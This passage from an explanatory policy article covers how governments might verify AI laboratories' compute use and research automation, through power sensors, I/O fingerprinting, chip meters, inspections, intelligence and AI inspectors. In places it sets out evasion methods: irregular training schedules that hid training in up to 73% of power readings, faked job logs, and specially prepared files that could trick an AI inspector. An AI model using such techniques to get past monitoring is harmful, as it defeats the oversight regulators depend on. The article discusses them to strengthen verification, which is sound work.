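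They also tested eight ways of disguising a training run. Only one, an extreme way of making the schedule irregular, worked against the five-minute readings, hiding training in up to 73% of them. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, this disguise also meant that training needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

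All the power data came from a simulation that gave one workload 90% of the AI computing power. Automated research might instead involve agents running hundreds of small experiments at once, each with its own rhythm of power use. Other machinery with a rhythm similar to an AI workload's could also cause false alarms.

Sensors closer to the chips give more detail but are easier for the company to interfere with. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gargiulo and Kulp that used a probe on a chip's power cables to separate training from other work with 97% accuracy. In another study, Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own readings and reached 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest cases when somebody had disguised the work.

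*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. If an examiner later had doubts, the company would have to show that its declared jobs accounted for the recorded traffic. This method can't detect a cluster that the company never declared.

A government could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which would stop the groups from being used together in a large training run, whatever the company reported. The chips could still run research agents, though. Most of these methods come from work on limiting large training runs, so they are less useful for measuring automation. Even a perfect detector would show only that a cluster was training a model, not whether a person or an AI system had designed the experiment.

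### Building the tools

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence. The last three, which rely on people, could provide some assurance with little preparation. Determined states could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices don't exist yet.

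*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes putting meters inside chips to record how much work each chip did and what kind. This would make reports harder to fake, but somebody would first have to design the meters and persuade chipmakers to include them.

IFP says that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It wants CAISI and industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium that would decide what needs verifying and by when, and fund the research. Hardware is a big obstacle, because one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. The consortium would arrange shared clusters, and companies would donate some of the equipment.

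It would also run contests in which teams each get a small cluster, sign mock agreements about how to use it, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. The final step would be a pilot data centre that combined all the methods. IFP acknowledges that no contest would test the methods as hard as a hostile country's intelligence service could.

American companies can start reporting before any of this is ready. IFP thinks the government could enforce domestic rules today by threatening legal action. A company that faked its logs would need many employees to keep quiet, and a court could order it to hand over their messages. Better technology matters most where no court has that power.

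### Laboratories in other countries

IFP recommends that a joint team from the NSA, the CIA and the FBI gather intelligence on Chinese laboratories, with access to all the raw intelligence on Chinese technology. The team's targets would include regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders and the laboratories' computer systems. The agencies would also use satellite images, infrared sensors and data on chip sales to find large data centres.

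Heat from a building can show that its chips are busy, but finding out how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI would probably take a well-placed insider or intercepted messages. Even the laboratory might not have calculated the figure. Intelligence is also hard to share as proof, because other countries can't easily check it and publishing it may expose the source.

The alternative is for countries to agree to check each other. Each would need to confirm that the other had accurately declared how it used its chips and had no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centres. IFP thinks an agreement signed today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down. It wanted American and Chinese officials to start discussing verification methods in their September 2026 talks. The American proposal that month for the two countries to notify each other of AI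 incidents was a much smaller step.

IFP cites Project Vela as a precedent, a US programme to verify that the Soviet Union was complying with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. But a nuclear explosion is much easier to detect than an agent choosing its next experiment. IFP says some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one allowing reinforcement learning only when it makes a model safer. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a limit on automation.

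### Secrets and scarce experts

Any agreement with China would presumably let Chinese inspectors or devices into American data centres, which might reveal far more to China than whether a company was following the rules. Domestic examiners pose a smaller version of the same risk, because an examiner who reads a laboratory's experiment logs learns which ideas work and might later take a job with a rival.

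Inspecting logs on the company's premises would make the logs harder to steal, but examiners would still remember what they read. IFP describes AI inspectors, which would examine sensitive files, answer a narrow question such as whether the company had broken an agreement, and then wipe their memory. A company might be able to trick such an inspector with specially prepared files. Verification devices can also give hackers and disloyal employees new ways into a data centre.

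Rules that keep examiners independent will also make them harder to recruit. Most of the people best able to spot misleading job logs have worked at the companies that produce them, and fewer would apply if they couldn't return to the industry for two years after leaving the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the government to run short of examiners' time before it runs short of skill. That may be too optimistic, given how few people work on verification now. A regulator with few examiners would do best to have them check random samples and follow up on tips from employees, and to ask for power readings when the totals don't add up.
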